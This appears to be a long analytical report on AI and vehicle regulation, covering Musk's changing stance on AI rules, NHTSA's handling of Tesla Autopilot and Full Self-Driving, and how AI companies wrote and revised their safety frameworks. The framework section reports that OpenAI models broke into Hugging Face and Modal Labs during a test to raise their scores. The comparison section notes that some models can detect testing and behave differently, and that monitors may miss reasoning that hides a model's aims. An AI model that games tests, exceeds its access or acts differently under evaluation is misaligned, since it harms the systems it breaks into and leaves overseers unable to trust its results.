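None of these laws concerned the loss of control or mass casualties that Musk usually warns about, so he can oppose them all and still want a safety regulator. The training-data case is harder to reconcile with his complaint in 2020 that OpenAI "should be more open", because the law requires only a summary of the data.

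### The order President Trump did not sign

In the spring of 2026, the Trump administration drafted an executive order on powerful AI models in response to Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company had withheld from general release because it was so capable at hacking. Under the draft, developers could volunteer their most advanced models to national-security agencies for testing up to 90 days before release. Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that officials spent weeks negotiating the text and briefed leading AI companies on it, and that at least Anthropic and OpenAI were in favour. According to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, the draft stated that it created no compulsory licence or approval, and companies had pushed to cut the 90 days to 14.

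Trump planned to sign the order on Thursday 21 May with technology executives present. He called off the ceremony a few hours before it was to start, when some of them were already on their way to Washington. "I didn't like certain aspects of it," he told reporters, and said he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

Accounts of what changed Trump's mind differ, and most rely on unnamed people. They agree most about the role of David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency until March. Kahn reported that Sacks attended briefings on the order that week and indicated that he would not oppose it. The night before the signing, Sacks began to raise concerns, and on Thursday morning he called the president, which surprised White House staff. He feared that voluntary vetting would work as a licence in practice and that a later administration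 could easily make it compulsory.

*The Washington Post* reported that Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, were also involved. According to Gulf News's summary of that report, last-minute calls from all three men convinced Trump not to sign. Semafor, citing people familiar with the matter, named the same three and attributed their success to allies at the National Economic Council and on the vice president's staff. *Politico* also listed Musk among the opponents, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump delays AI executive order after tech industry pushback* (2026).

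Musk denied it on X, writing, "This is false. I still don't know what was in that executive order." He said Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign it. Meta likewise said Zuckerberg and Trump had talked only after the president withdrew the order. Kahn's article, published the day after the cancellation, mentions neither denial.

The most careful account is Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), which placed all three men's conversations with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Its source gave a simpler main reason for the delay, that the president "just hates regulation". Axios did not report what Musk said to Trump. The timing is consistent with Musk's denial if Trump had made up his mind before they spoke.

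The dispute is therefore narrower than the headlines suggested. Musk does not dispute that he and Trump talked, only that they talked before the decision and that he knew what the order contained. He had an obvious motive to say so, and his ignorance would be a little surprising, since officials had briefed leading AI companies. The anonymous sources may have had motives too. One government official told Axios that in political technology circles "everyone hates each other". Sacks probably influenced the decision, and Trump needed little persuading. No one has proved that Musk did anything to stop the order, so an argument about his sincerity should not rest on that claim. Trump signed a scaled-back version in June (Ehsan, 2026, *Trump Just Signed a Scaled-Back AI Executive Order*).

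### Four positions in one month

On 1 September 2026, Musk addressed a meeting of G20 ministers in North Carolina, where the US government was urging other countries not to write new AI rules. He said that EU policy "inhibits progress", according to Geo News' *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G20 tech meeting* (2026). Drawing on news-agency reports, the Korean journalist 정 (2026) wrote in *머스크·저커버그, G20에 "AI 규제 풀고 데이터센터 늘려야"* that Musk said governments should allow new technology by default and regulate it when problems appear. Musk also predicted that AI could enlarge the world economy by 20 to 30% a year.

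In 2017, he told US governors almost the opposite, arguing that regulators who waited for AI to cause harm would be too late. He may have meant technology in general, with an exception for the most dangerous AI, but the reports don't mention one.

Around the same time, Musk, Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, separately urged Trump to reject a proposed AI regulator, *The Wall Street Journal* reported. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had suggested an industry-funded body that would test frontier models before release. He based the idea on FINRA, which makes binding rules for American stockbrokers under government supervision. The three executives feared that such a body would concentrate influence among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to *Zuckerberg, Musk and Huang Reportedly Urged Trump to Reject AI Regulator* (Abdullahi, 2026). Trump did not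 go ahead with it.

Their fear was reasonable, since the biggest and best-regarded members of an industry body can easily end up writing its rules. The three reportedly asked Trump to keep his light-touch approach, though a supporter of regulation could have asked for a fairer board or a government agency instead. Musk had offered an alternative of a kind in July, when he proposed that rival laboratories review each other's models.

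On 12 September, Amodei published his essay on slowing AI development. Musk, who had singled him out for criticism in 2020, replied within hours, "Dario is right." Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reported that Altman also agreed and, unlike Musk in his reply, promised that OpenAI, like Anthropic, would give independent evaluators access similar to that of its employees.

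Trump rejected the idea the next day, telling reporters at his golf resort in Ireland that "whoever wins with AI wins" and blaming "negative forces" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He later called the premise a "sick conspiracy". Grech (2026) wrote in *Dario Is Right* that five days after the essay appeared, neither Musk nor Altman had publicly defended the position they had endorsed, and argued that Musk had lost nothing by posting. If the *Journal*'s report is correct, Musk could get the president's attention when he wanted to stop an AI proposal. At the end of the month, Musk signed the White House's voluntary accord (WBAP, 2026, *Zuckerberg, Musk And Pichai Sign ‘Morally Binding’ AI Safety Pledge*).

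### When asking for regulation costs something

Economists call a statement a costly signal if a person who did not mean it would find it too expensive to make. Suppose a chief executive publicly asks for a rule. Let *R* be the goodwill the company gains by asking, *C* the net cost of the rule to the company, and *q* the amount by which the request raises the chance that the rule passes. A company that does not want the rule still profits by asking for it if

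*R* > *qC*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the goodwill is worth $1 million and the rule would cost the company $500 million. Asking for the rule is then worthwhile as long as it raises the rule's chances by less than 0.2 percentage points. A vague request that no legislature is considering easily meets that condition, so it reveals little about the speaker. A request for a specific bill just before a close vote reveals much more. If the rule would hurt competitors more than the company itself, *C* can even be negative, in which case even a cynical chief executive should ask for it.

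| Musk's call | Chance of leading to a rule | Cost to his own company |
|---|---|---|
| Post of February 2020 | Very low, with no bill or regulator named | Unknown, as he defined no rules |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Low | About nil, perhaps a gain, as xAI had no model |
| SB 1047, August 2024 | Substantial, two days before the Assembly voted | Audits, a shutdown capability, possible lawsuits |
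| "Dario is right", September 2026 | Low, with the president hostile | Large if all developers slowed, nil from the post |

Only Musk's support for SB 1047 was clearly costly, and the cost was limited. An annual audit costs little compared with a training run of more than $100 million, and Musk probably had little influence on California's Democratic legislature and governor by then. Still, his post in support of the bill was more than OpenAI, Google or Meta would offer.

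A voluntary step is usually a stronger signal than any request, because the company is certain to bear the burden, rather than bearing it only with probability *q*. Musk could have published Grok 4's test results on the day of its release, or matched Altman's promise about evaluators. xAI did less voluntarily than its main competitors, at times when matching them would have been easy.

### Three explanations of Musk's record

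One explanation is that Musk has always wanted light rules that apply to everyone. This fits the referee who only observes and xAI's decision to sign the safety part of the European code and reject the rest. It also fits his opposition to the Hassabis plan, if he thought that three rivals would control it. His support for SB 1047 is harder to explain, since compulsory audits and lawsuits are not especially light. The cancelled order matters even more, because a voluntary test with an explicit promise of no licensing is about as light as a rule can be. If Musk did lobby against the order, this explanation is wrong, but if his denial is true, the episode is not evidence about his views.

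He may instead have lost faith in the government's ability to regulate AI. The best evidence for this is his speech to the G20 ministers, his July proposal, which left the government as a last resort, and his time in 2025 running a federal cost-cutting programme. But the timing is a problem for this explanation. By August 2024 Musk had been feuding with securities and road-safety regulators for years. That month he proposed a commission on government efficiency in a broadcast conversation with Trump, and two weeks later he endorsed SB 1047. He evidently still wanted a law then despite his low opinion of government, and he has not publicly explained what changed afterwards.

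Commercial interest explains the timing better. Musk supported a pause when he had no model of his own, and his opposition to particular rules grew as his AI business did. xAI became part of SpaceX in February 2026. In the quarter that SpaceX reported in August, its AI revenue was $2.56 billion, 247% more than a year earlier, and $15.83 billion of its $18.37 billion in capital spending went on AI computing, according to *Gang of 3* (Duprey, 2026). SpaceX therefore spent about six times its AI revenue on AI computing, and it would lose a great deal if a regulator delayed its models. Tesla's lobbying has also grown. It spent $760,000 on lobbying the federal government in the first quarter of 2026, almost half of its total for 2025, according to the Revolving Door Project, a campaign group critical of Musk. These figures cover every subject Tesla lobbies on, so they are weak evidence about AI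 in particular.

Musk's support for SB 1047 is some evidence against the commercial explanation, though not decisive. In August 2024 xAI was behind OpenAI and Google, and a trailing company can gain from a law that slows the leaders even if it must obey the law too. By the same reasoning, any laboratory behind the frontier would benefit commercially from saying "Dario is right." But an explanation that fits both support for regulation and opposition to it predicts very little, and Musk had warned about AI for years before he had an AI laboratory to protect.

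On balance, Musk's fear of AI looks genuine and long-standing, but since 2025 his support for any particular rule has depended heavily on how it would affect his companies. SpaceX now has billions of dollars a year in AI revenue at stake, so his response to another bill like SB 1047, close to a vote and binding on xAI, would be a better test of his support for regulation than his posts.

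## How Tesla's driving software is regulated

Tesla already had a regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), when Musk called for AI regulation in 2020. NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, can demand a car maker's records, test its cars and force it to recall them. Outside bodies with legal powers have regulated few other advanced AI products for so long, so Tesla's record is a fair test of what Musk asked for.

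### How self-certification works

American car makers need no government approval to put a new model on sale. They work under *self-certification*, in which the maker declares that its product meets the rules and the regulator checks afterwards:

1. NHTSA writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which set minimum requirements for brakes, lights, airbags and other parts.
2. The maker decides how to establish that its car complies, and fixes a label to each one certifying that it meets every standard that applies.
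3. The maker sells the car. NHTSA tests a sample of models each year and can ask for the evidence behind a label.
4. If complaints or crashes suggest a dangerous defect, NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation. It can upgrade this to an engineering analysis, which Sriram and Shepardson of Reuters described as a required step before the agency can seek a recall.
5. The maker usually files the recall itself once the agency has shown it the evidence. If it refuses, NHTSA can order one, and the maker can fight the order in court.
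6. If the repair seems not to work, NHTSA opens another inquiry, called a recall query.

No federal standard specifies how well software like Autopilot must drive or how closely it must monitor the driver, so Tesla had nothing to certify Autopilot against. The main legal limit is the general ban on defects that pose an unreasonable risk to safety, and NHTSA usually has to rely on crashes to show that such a defect exists.

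The Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, shows how much self-certification leaves to the maker. Tesla itself certified the car, which has no permanent steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, and began commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency opened an audit the same day, partly to find out how far Tesla had relied on its view that some standards did not apply to such a car. A maker whose car cannot meet a standard can instead ask NHTSA for an exemption, but by certifying the Cybercab, Tesla could start service without waiting for a decision. The agency's exemption programme for automated vehicles covered only imports until 2025, when NHTSA extended it to American-made ones, according to the Automotive Service Association's *Federal government announces less stringent rules for autonomous vehicles*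 (2025).

### The Autopilot investigation

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021, after Teslas using it ran into parked emergency vehicles. It upgraded the case to an engineering analysis on 8 June 2022. NHTSA usually decides within a year of that step whether to seek a recall, according to Fortune (2022), but this time it took 18 months.

Investigators reviewed 956 crashes from January 2018 to August 2023. They set aside 489, mostly because there was too little data, another driver was at fault or Autopilot was not fully in use. Thirteen of the other 467 crashes killed a total of 14 people, according to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024). The 467 crashes fell into three groups. The last column of the table counts crashes of the same types in cars that already had Tesla's later repair.

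| What happened | Before the recall | After the repair, by spring 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The car hit a vehicle, object or person in its path | 211 | 9 |
| The car lost its grip, often on a wet road | 145 | 6 |
| The driver switched off automatic steering, apparently without noticing | 111 | 5 |
| **Total** | **467** | **20** |

All 13 fatal crashes were in the first group. For 109 crashes in that group, investigators could determine how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. It was at least five seconds in 59 of them and at least ten in 19. Most drivers braked in the last second or not at all. Yet according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), these drivers had passed Tesla's checks on whether they were paying attention. Tesla had set its own standard for driver attention, and it was too weak.

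NHTSA also demanded data from other car makers and tested their systems. It concluded that Tesla was an "industry outlier" because it combined a permissive system with weak monitoring. When a driver tried to correct the steering, Autopilot resisted and then switched its own steering off, while the competing systems that NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed. Tesla could not have made this comparison alone, since its competitors had no reason to send it their engineering records.

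The investigation did not establish whether Autopilot makes driving more dangerous overall. Tesla has long published figures in which cars on Autopilot travel farther between crashes than cars without it. But its cars generally report a crash automatically only when an airbag or similar device deploys, and airbags deploy in 18% of the crashes that US police record. NHTSA therefore called the true crash rate uncertain and based its finding of a defect on how the crashes happened. Even if Autopilot prevents more crashes than it causes, it could still have a defect that Tesla could repair cheaply.

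### The recall and the doubts about the repair

NHTSA began meeting with Tesla about its concerns on 16 October 2023. On 12 December, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States, but said it disagreed with the agency's findings, according to Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot is again under NHTSA investigation after doubts over recall remedy* (2024).

Tesla sent the repair over the internet, so no owner had to visit a garage. The new software enlarged the warnings, monitored drivers more strictly near traffic lights and stop signs and just after they switched Autopilot on, and suspended Autopilot for a week if a driver repeatedly ignored the warnings. Tesla also added an optional setting that switched off cruise control when a driver overrode the steering, so that the driver would notice the car slowing down.

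By January 2026 the update had reached 98.8% of the cars, according to totals in NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Recalls that require a dealer visit rarely come close to that. Musk had complained earlier in 2023 that calling a software update a recall was "just flat wrong". The word does suggest something slower, but in a recall the law also requires the company to describe the defect, notify the owners and report its progress, and the agency can reopen the case if the repair fails.

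NHTSA did so on 25 April 2024, the day it closed the original investigation. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes in repaired cars. That is too few to show whether crashes had become rarer, but the mix of crash types had barely changed, and collisions with something in the car's path still made up 45%. Agency testers who covered the cabin camera found that the update had not changed when the warnings began. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), the optional setting was off by default in repaired cars, and a driver could change it while driving. Fortune (2024) quoted Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving at Carnegie Mellon University, as saying that Tesla had "tried to do the least possible remedy".

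NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion on whether the repair worked by December 2026, five years after it opened the case. Because NHTSA can force a recall, Tesla updated two million cars even though it evidently thought the update was unnecessary. However, Tesla designed the update, and NHTSA did not have to approve it first.

### The duty to report crashes

NHTSA could examine so many crashes partly because it has required manufacturers to report them since June 2021. The requirement covers "Level 2" systems such as Autopilot, which steer and control speed while the driver supervises, and automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions. A company must report a crash if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, involved a pedestrian or cyclist, or set off an airbag.

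NHTSA relaxed the duty from 16 June 2025, although some people had expected the second Trump administration to repeal it, according to the law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. Companies now have five days to report a serious crash instead of one. They also no longer have to report a Level 2 crash just because a car needed towing. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticised that change, and the 18% figure for airbags gives the criticism some weight. If a car drives itself into a ditch without injuring anyone or setting off an airbag, the crash may still reveal the same fault as a fatal one.

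Reuters reported in December 2024 that Trump's transition team had recommended abolishing the crash-reporting requirement, which Tesla also opposed. People familiar with the company's thinking told Reuters that Tesla considered the published data misleading because its cars report crashes automatically and competitors' cars often do not. The complaint is partly fair, and NHTSA avoids comparing manufacturers by raw crash counts for this reason. But it is a better argument for making other companies collect more data than for abolishing the requirement.

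The reporting burden is also small. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) estimates it at 19,208 hours a year for all companies together, or about ten full-time jobs. The agency refused a request to drop Level 2 systems, saying that reports on them had informed numerous investigations. The current order expires in 2028, but the agency plans to turn it into a permanent regulation.

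In August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit because many of Tesla's crash reports had arrived months after the crashes. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. Under the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), NHTSA can fine a company up to $27,874 a day for late or false reports, to a maximum of about $139 million, which is roughly Tesla's revenue for half a day in 2025.

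Companies may also ask NHTSA to keep three items from the public: the software version, whether the car was somewhere the system was designed to work, and the description of what happened. Tesla withheld all three after two crashes in October 2025, in which a Model 3 stopped in a freeway lane with driver assistance on, other vehicles hit it, and its driver died. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) described the reports. In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) covered three more deaths, again from redacted records. Tesla argues that competitors could use the details to judge each version of its software. NHTSA sees the full reports, so it can still investigate, but outsiders can't tell whether the software was to blame or whether the agency is doing its job.

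### Full Self-Driving and the robotaxis

NHTSA's largest open case concerns Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable Level 2 package. In October 2024 the agency began studying whether the software detects when sun glare, fog or dust obscures its cameras' view. When it upgraded the case on 18 March 2026, it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes the agency reviewed, the software gave a warning only immediately before impact or not at all. The number of cars under investigation had meanwhile grown from 2.4 million to 3.2 million, because a company can keep selling cars while a case is open.

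The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began work on a better detection system the next day. Tesla concluded that the improvement might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. The agency also suspects that there were more such crashes than it knows about, because Tesla described gaps in how it stored and labelled its data. Electrek reported in July that NHTSA had demanded the records behind an internal Tesla document about radar, which Tesla began removing from its cars in 2021, and had asked about 15 marketing claims by Tesla and Musk. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026) summarised Electrek's report in Chinese.

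NHTSA opened another investigation in October 2025 into cars on Full Self-Driving that ran red lights or entered lanes of oncoming traffic. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Several cars had problems at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which Tesla has since addressed. In January 2026 Tesla asked for five more weeks to answer some of the agency's questions. It called three large requests in quick succession "unduly burdensome" and still had 8,313 records to read by hand, according to a log from NHTSA (2026). The agency, which had lost staff in 2025 while Musk was advising the government, granted the extension.

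Investigations can also clear a product. In April 2026 NHTSA closed a case on a Tesla feature that lets owners summon their cars across a car park, Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reported. The agency had found about 100 crashes, mostly minor, and no injuries. NHTSA investigates other companies too. In November 2026 it opened a recall query into whether Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, had properly fixed how its cars behave around school buses, according to CBT News' *NHTSA closes probe into Tesla Actually Smart Summon*.

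State law matters more once nobody is at the wheel. California requires companies to get permits before they test or run cars without a driver, and at the start of 2026 Tesla had permission only to test with a driver. Tesla launched its robotaxis in Texas, which then required little beyond insurance, a recording device and compliance with traffic law. A Texas law passed in 2025 requires state authorisation, but a company gets it largely by attesting that its cars meet the conditions. NHTSA is also considering a petition from a member of the public who alleges that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records four reports and no crashes.

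### California's case over the names

NHTSA observed in 2024 that the name "Autopilot" may lead drivers to trust the system too much. California has done more about Tesla's marketing. The state's motor-vehicle department, which licenses car makers and dealers, accused Tesla in 2022 of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". In December 2025 the department adopted a judge's finding that the marketing was deceptive. The judge had proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state, but the department gave the company time to change its wording first.

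Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, and in February 2026 the department announced that it would not suspend the licences. Tesla then sued to overturn the finding. Tesla had used the names for years before the case began, and more than three years passed before it changed one of them. It seems to have done so because it risked losing sales in its largest American market, a bigger threat than a fine capped at half a day's revenue.

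### Approval before sale in Europe

European countries use *type approval*, under which a maker may not sell a model until a public authority has certified it. The maker applies to the authority in one country, a laboratory tests whether a sample vehicle meets the rules, and the authority grants or refuses a certificate. Other EU countries normally have to accept the certificate. A later software change that affects what the authority certified needs approval too.

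Tesla opened a test version of Full Self-Driving to any North American buyer in November 2022. Dutch drivers waited more than three years longer, until the Dutch authority approved the supervised version in April 2026 under a United Nations regulation on driver assistance. Popa reported that an EU-wide vote was expected that October. Tesla's data do not provide reliable crash rates, so nobody can say whether the Dutch delay led to more deaths or fewer.

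Approval before sale catches faults that show up in tests before the product reaches customers. It is less effective against faults that appear only once in millions of miles and against products that behave differently during testing. The United States requires this approval for emissions, though not for crash safety. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests there and in Europe because their software detected the tests and reduced emissions only during them. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by measuring the cars' emissions on ordinary roads.

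Type approval also has conflicts of interest. The maker pays for the tests and can choose which country's authority to approach, so a lenient authority can attract more business. The EU responded to the diesel scandal by letting the European Commission test cars itself and order recalls. Approval does not guarantee openness either. At Tesla's request, the Dutch authority sealed its reasons for approving the company's software.

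### Boeing and delegated certification

Aircraft in the United States also need approval before they carry passengers. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough engineers to check every part, so it delegates much of the work to the manufacturer's employees, who act on the agency's behalf while the manufacturer pays them and decides their promotions. Boeing's 737 MAX went through this process and entered service in 2017.

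The MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down without any action by the pilots. It relied on a single sensor at a time. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development, and key FAA officials did not learn of the change. When the sensor gave false readings, MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

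A US House committee reported in 2020 that Boeing employees working on the FAA's behalf had known of safety problems and not told the agency. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of the delegated employees who responded said they had felt undue pressure. The delegated employees had expertise the FAA lacked, but also a conflict of interest that a government inspector would not have had. Congress kept delegation because the FAA could not work without it, but required the agency to approve the people who do this work and made it illegal for a manufacturer to interfere with them.

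| System | Who checks before sale | Who pays the checker | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| US cars | The maker | The maker | Nobody in advance, though NHTSA can force a recall |
| European cars | A national authority and its test laboratories | The maker, through fees | The authority |
| US aircraft | The FAA and the maker's own employees | Taxpayers for FAA staff, the maker for its employees | The FAA |

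### How far the comparison with AI models goes

A US developer of general-purpose AI, like a car maker, largely decides for itself when a product is ready for release. NHTSA found that Tesla made drivers responsible for supervising Autopilot but checked too loosely whether they were doing so. It treated the resulting misuse as foreseeable and therefore as Tesla's problem to fix. The same weakness could easily recur in general-purpose AI. A company that tells people to review what an AI agent does, but designs the agent so that they rarely will, is likewise using the user's responsibility as an excuse.

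Recalls could work better for some AI models than for cars. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it from every user within minutes. But if the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make the model work), anyone may have a copy, and the developer can't recall those copies.

The comparison is weakest on timing. NHTSA built its case from 467 crashes over more than five years, each small enough for society to absorb while the agency learned. It could not have done the same with a single, enormous harm, the kind Musk warned the governors about in 2017. An AI model can also do damage inside the laboratory, before there is a sale to regulate. For these dangers, a regulator would need the power to stop a release, as the FAA and the European authorities have.

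However, approval in advance depends on a good test. A driving examiner can list most of what a car must not do, but people use general-purpose models for tasks their developers never thought of. Some models can also tell when they are being tested, so they could behave differently during tests, as Volkswagen's cars did, without any engineer intending it. An AI agency without its own experts would have to rely on the developers' staff, as the FAA relied on Boeing's. Reports of accidents and near misses, which new laws in California and the EU require from AI developers in some cases, would help such an agency build its own expertise.

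## Company safety policies and voluntary pledges

The Dutch authority approved Tesla's supervised driving software before Dutch drivers could use it. A new AI model does not need approval from any US agency, so when a model looks dangerous, its developer relies on a safety framework, a policy it wrote itself. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and twelve companies had one by the end of 2025.

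### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a set of if-then rules. The developer picks a dangerous capability, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, sets a threshold for it, and tests each new model against that threshold. If a model reaches it, the developer must put certain safeguards in place before going further, and must stop if it can't.

OpenAI calls its safety policy the Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version has two thresholds for hacking, High and Critical. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal.

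| Step | What happens | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Set the threshold | OpenAI defines "Critical" in words, with no test score attached | OpenAI, which can also amend the definition |
| Run the tests | Staff give the model hacking tasks, sometimes with outside testers | OpenAI, which chooses the tasks and invites the outsiders |
| Interpret the results | An internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the model has reached the threshold | OpenAI employees |
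| Require a safeguard | A Critical model needs protections during development as well as before release | OpenAI, which decides how much protection is enough |
| Proceed or stop | The group makes a recommendation, and development should halt until OpenAI has specified adequate protections | OpenAI's leaders, with oversight from a board committee |

Interpreting the results leaves the most room for judgement. "Many" systems could mean five or five hundred, so two honest engineers could read the same results and disagree about whether a model is Critical. The sellers' and buyers' agents valued the same company very differently, even though their question was narrower and no product launch depended on the answer.

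OpenAI had to apply the threshold in the summer of 2026. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI's models had broken into the AI companies Hugging Face and Modal Labs during a cybersecurity test to try to raise their own scores. Separately, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, "may meet" the Critical threshold. The company slowed its work, partly by pausing some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards, for two weeks.

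Under the 2025 wording, OpenAI should halt development if a model does meet the threshold. Because the evidence was preliminary, OpenAI could choose a milder response, and it alone decided how strong the evidence was. The break-ins also exposed a gap in policies that focus on release, because the models did their damage while OpenAI was still testing them.

OpenAI adopted a simpler rule at the same time. Its monitoring software should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and if they can't, they must pause the training run, according to Fortune (2026). This rule is much harder to get around than the Critical threshold, because work stops unless somebody can explain the alert, rather than continuing until somebody concludes that the model is dangerous. It still depends on the monitors detecting the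 problem, and Fortune pointed out that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect its real aims. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, the new monitoring requires 20% more computing power during development.

### Scores for the pledges and the policies

In July 2023 seven AI developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight safety commitments to President Joe Biden's administration. These included testing models before release and protecting model weights from theft. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

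*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping these promises. The average score was just over half the available points, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. The seven original signatories averaged about 69%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged about 45%. That difference may have little to do with sincerity, since the later group included firms such as Adobe and IBM, for which some of the promises mattered less.

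The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. A zero means a company disclosed nothing that earned a point, though it may still have protected its weights well. Companies have good reason to keep security details from potential thieves, but outsiders can't hold a company to a promise if they can't tell whether the company kept it.

The most detailed assessment of the frameworks themselves comes from SaferAI, a French nonprofit. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve companies' policies on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 8%.

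The researchers also calculated that a company would score 54% if it copied the best practice of any competitor on every criterion. That is three times the median, so most companies could improve a great deal without inventing anything. The gap was widest in governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them, where a company using the best existing practices would score 75% and the median company scored 20%. This is a little surprising, because governance is where AI developers can borrow most from older industries and need no new science.

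The detailed scores show where the policies are weakest as promises:

- Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them.
- Most wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, and left it unclear who had the final decision.
- Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.
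- Several measured the risk of their own models relative to competitors' models.

A policy like this works better as an internal planning document than as a public promise, which is roughly what Stelling and colleagues conclude. Their scores have limits. They graded what companies wrote, and a company can do more than it writes, or less, as xAI did when it missed its own deadline. The benchmark also came from an earlier paper led by co-author Siméon Campos, and other experts might weigh the criteria differently. The researchers acknowledge that low scores may be natural in an industry with only a few years of practice, compared with decades in aviation.

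The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* of December 2025 graded companies on their conduct as well as their documents. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five companies grades in the D range. No company scored above a D on preparing for the loss of control over AI. The institute campaigns for stricter rules, so it has an interest in giving low grades, but SaferAI ranked the companies in much the same order using a different method.

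In April 2026, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) made a broader comparison, setting the laboratories' voluntary commitments beside five other ways of governing AI, including the US regulation of medical devices. It described the commitments as the weakest institutional design of the six. Rost rated accountability in the medical-device system as strong because the regulator can demand evidence, hear objections in public and take a product off the market. One analyst made all the ratings. It is hard to object to including the voluntary commitments, though, because, as Rost notes, they are the arrangement actually operating for the most capable systems.

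### How Anthropic and OpenAI rewrote their policies

A company that writes its own rules can also change them. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, and not to resume until the safeguards caught up.

In May 2025, Anthropic slightly narrowed a stricter security standard about a week before applying it for the first time, with the release of Claude Opus 4. Under the change, the company no longer had to guard against some sophisticated insiders. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, objected that Anthropic had weakened the requirement just before it took effect.

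The larger change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development even if its competitors did not. The new policy separated what the company would do by itself from what it thought the industry should do. Anthropic would now delay development if its leaders believed it was ahead in the AI race and the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised to report regularly to the public on the risks of its models and to publish a plan for improving its safeguards.

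Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that it would help nobody if the company stopped training while its competitors carried on. The company added that the most careful developers would lose influence if they alone held back. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had seen a draft and liked the emphasis on public reporting, but he saw the change as a sign that methods for controlling the risks were not keeping up with the models. He also worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could build up gradually, with no single moment that alerted people to it.

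OpenAI had already prepared for the same situation in April 2025, when it added a clause under which it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a severe danger, saying its usage rules could handle it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, noticed that the company no longer required safety tests for many fine-tuned versions of its models (those with extra training for a particular task), a change it had left out of its own summary.

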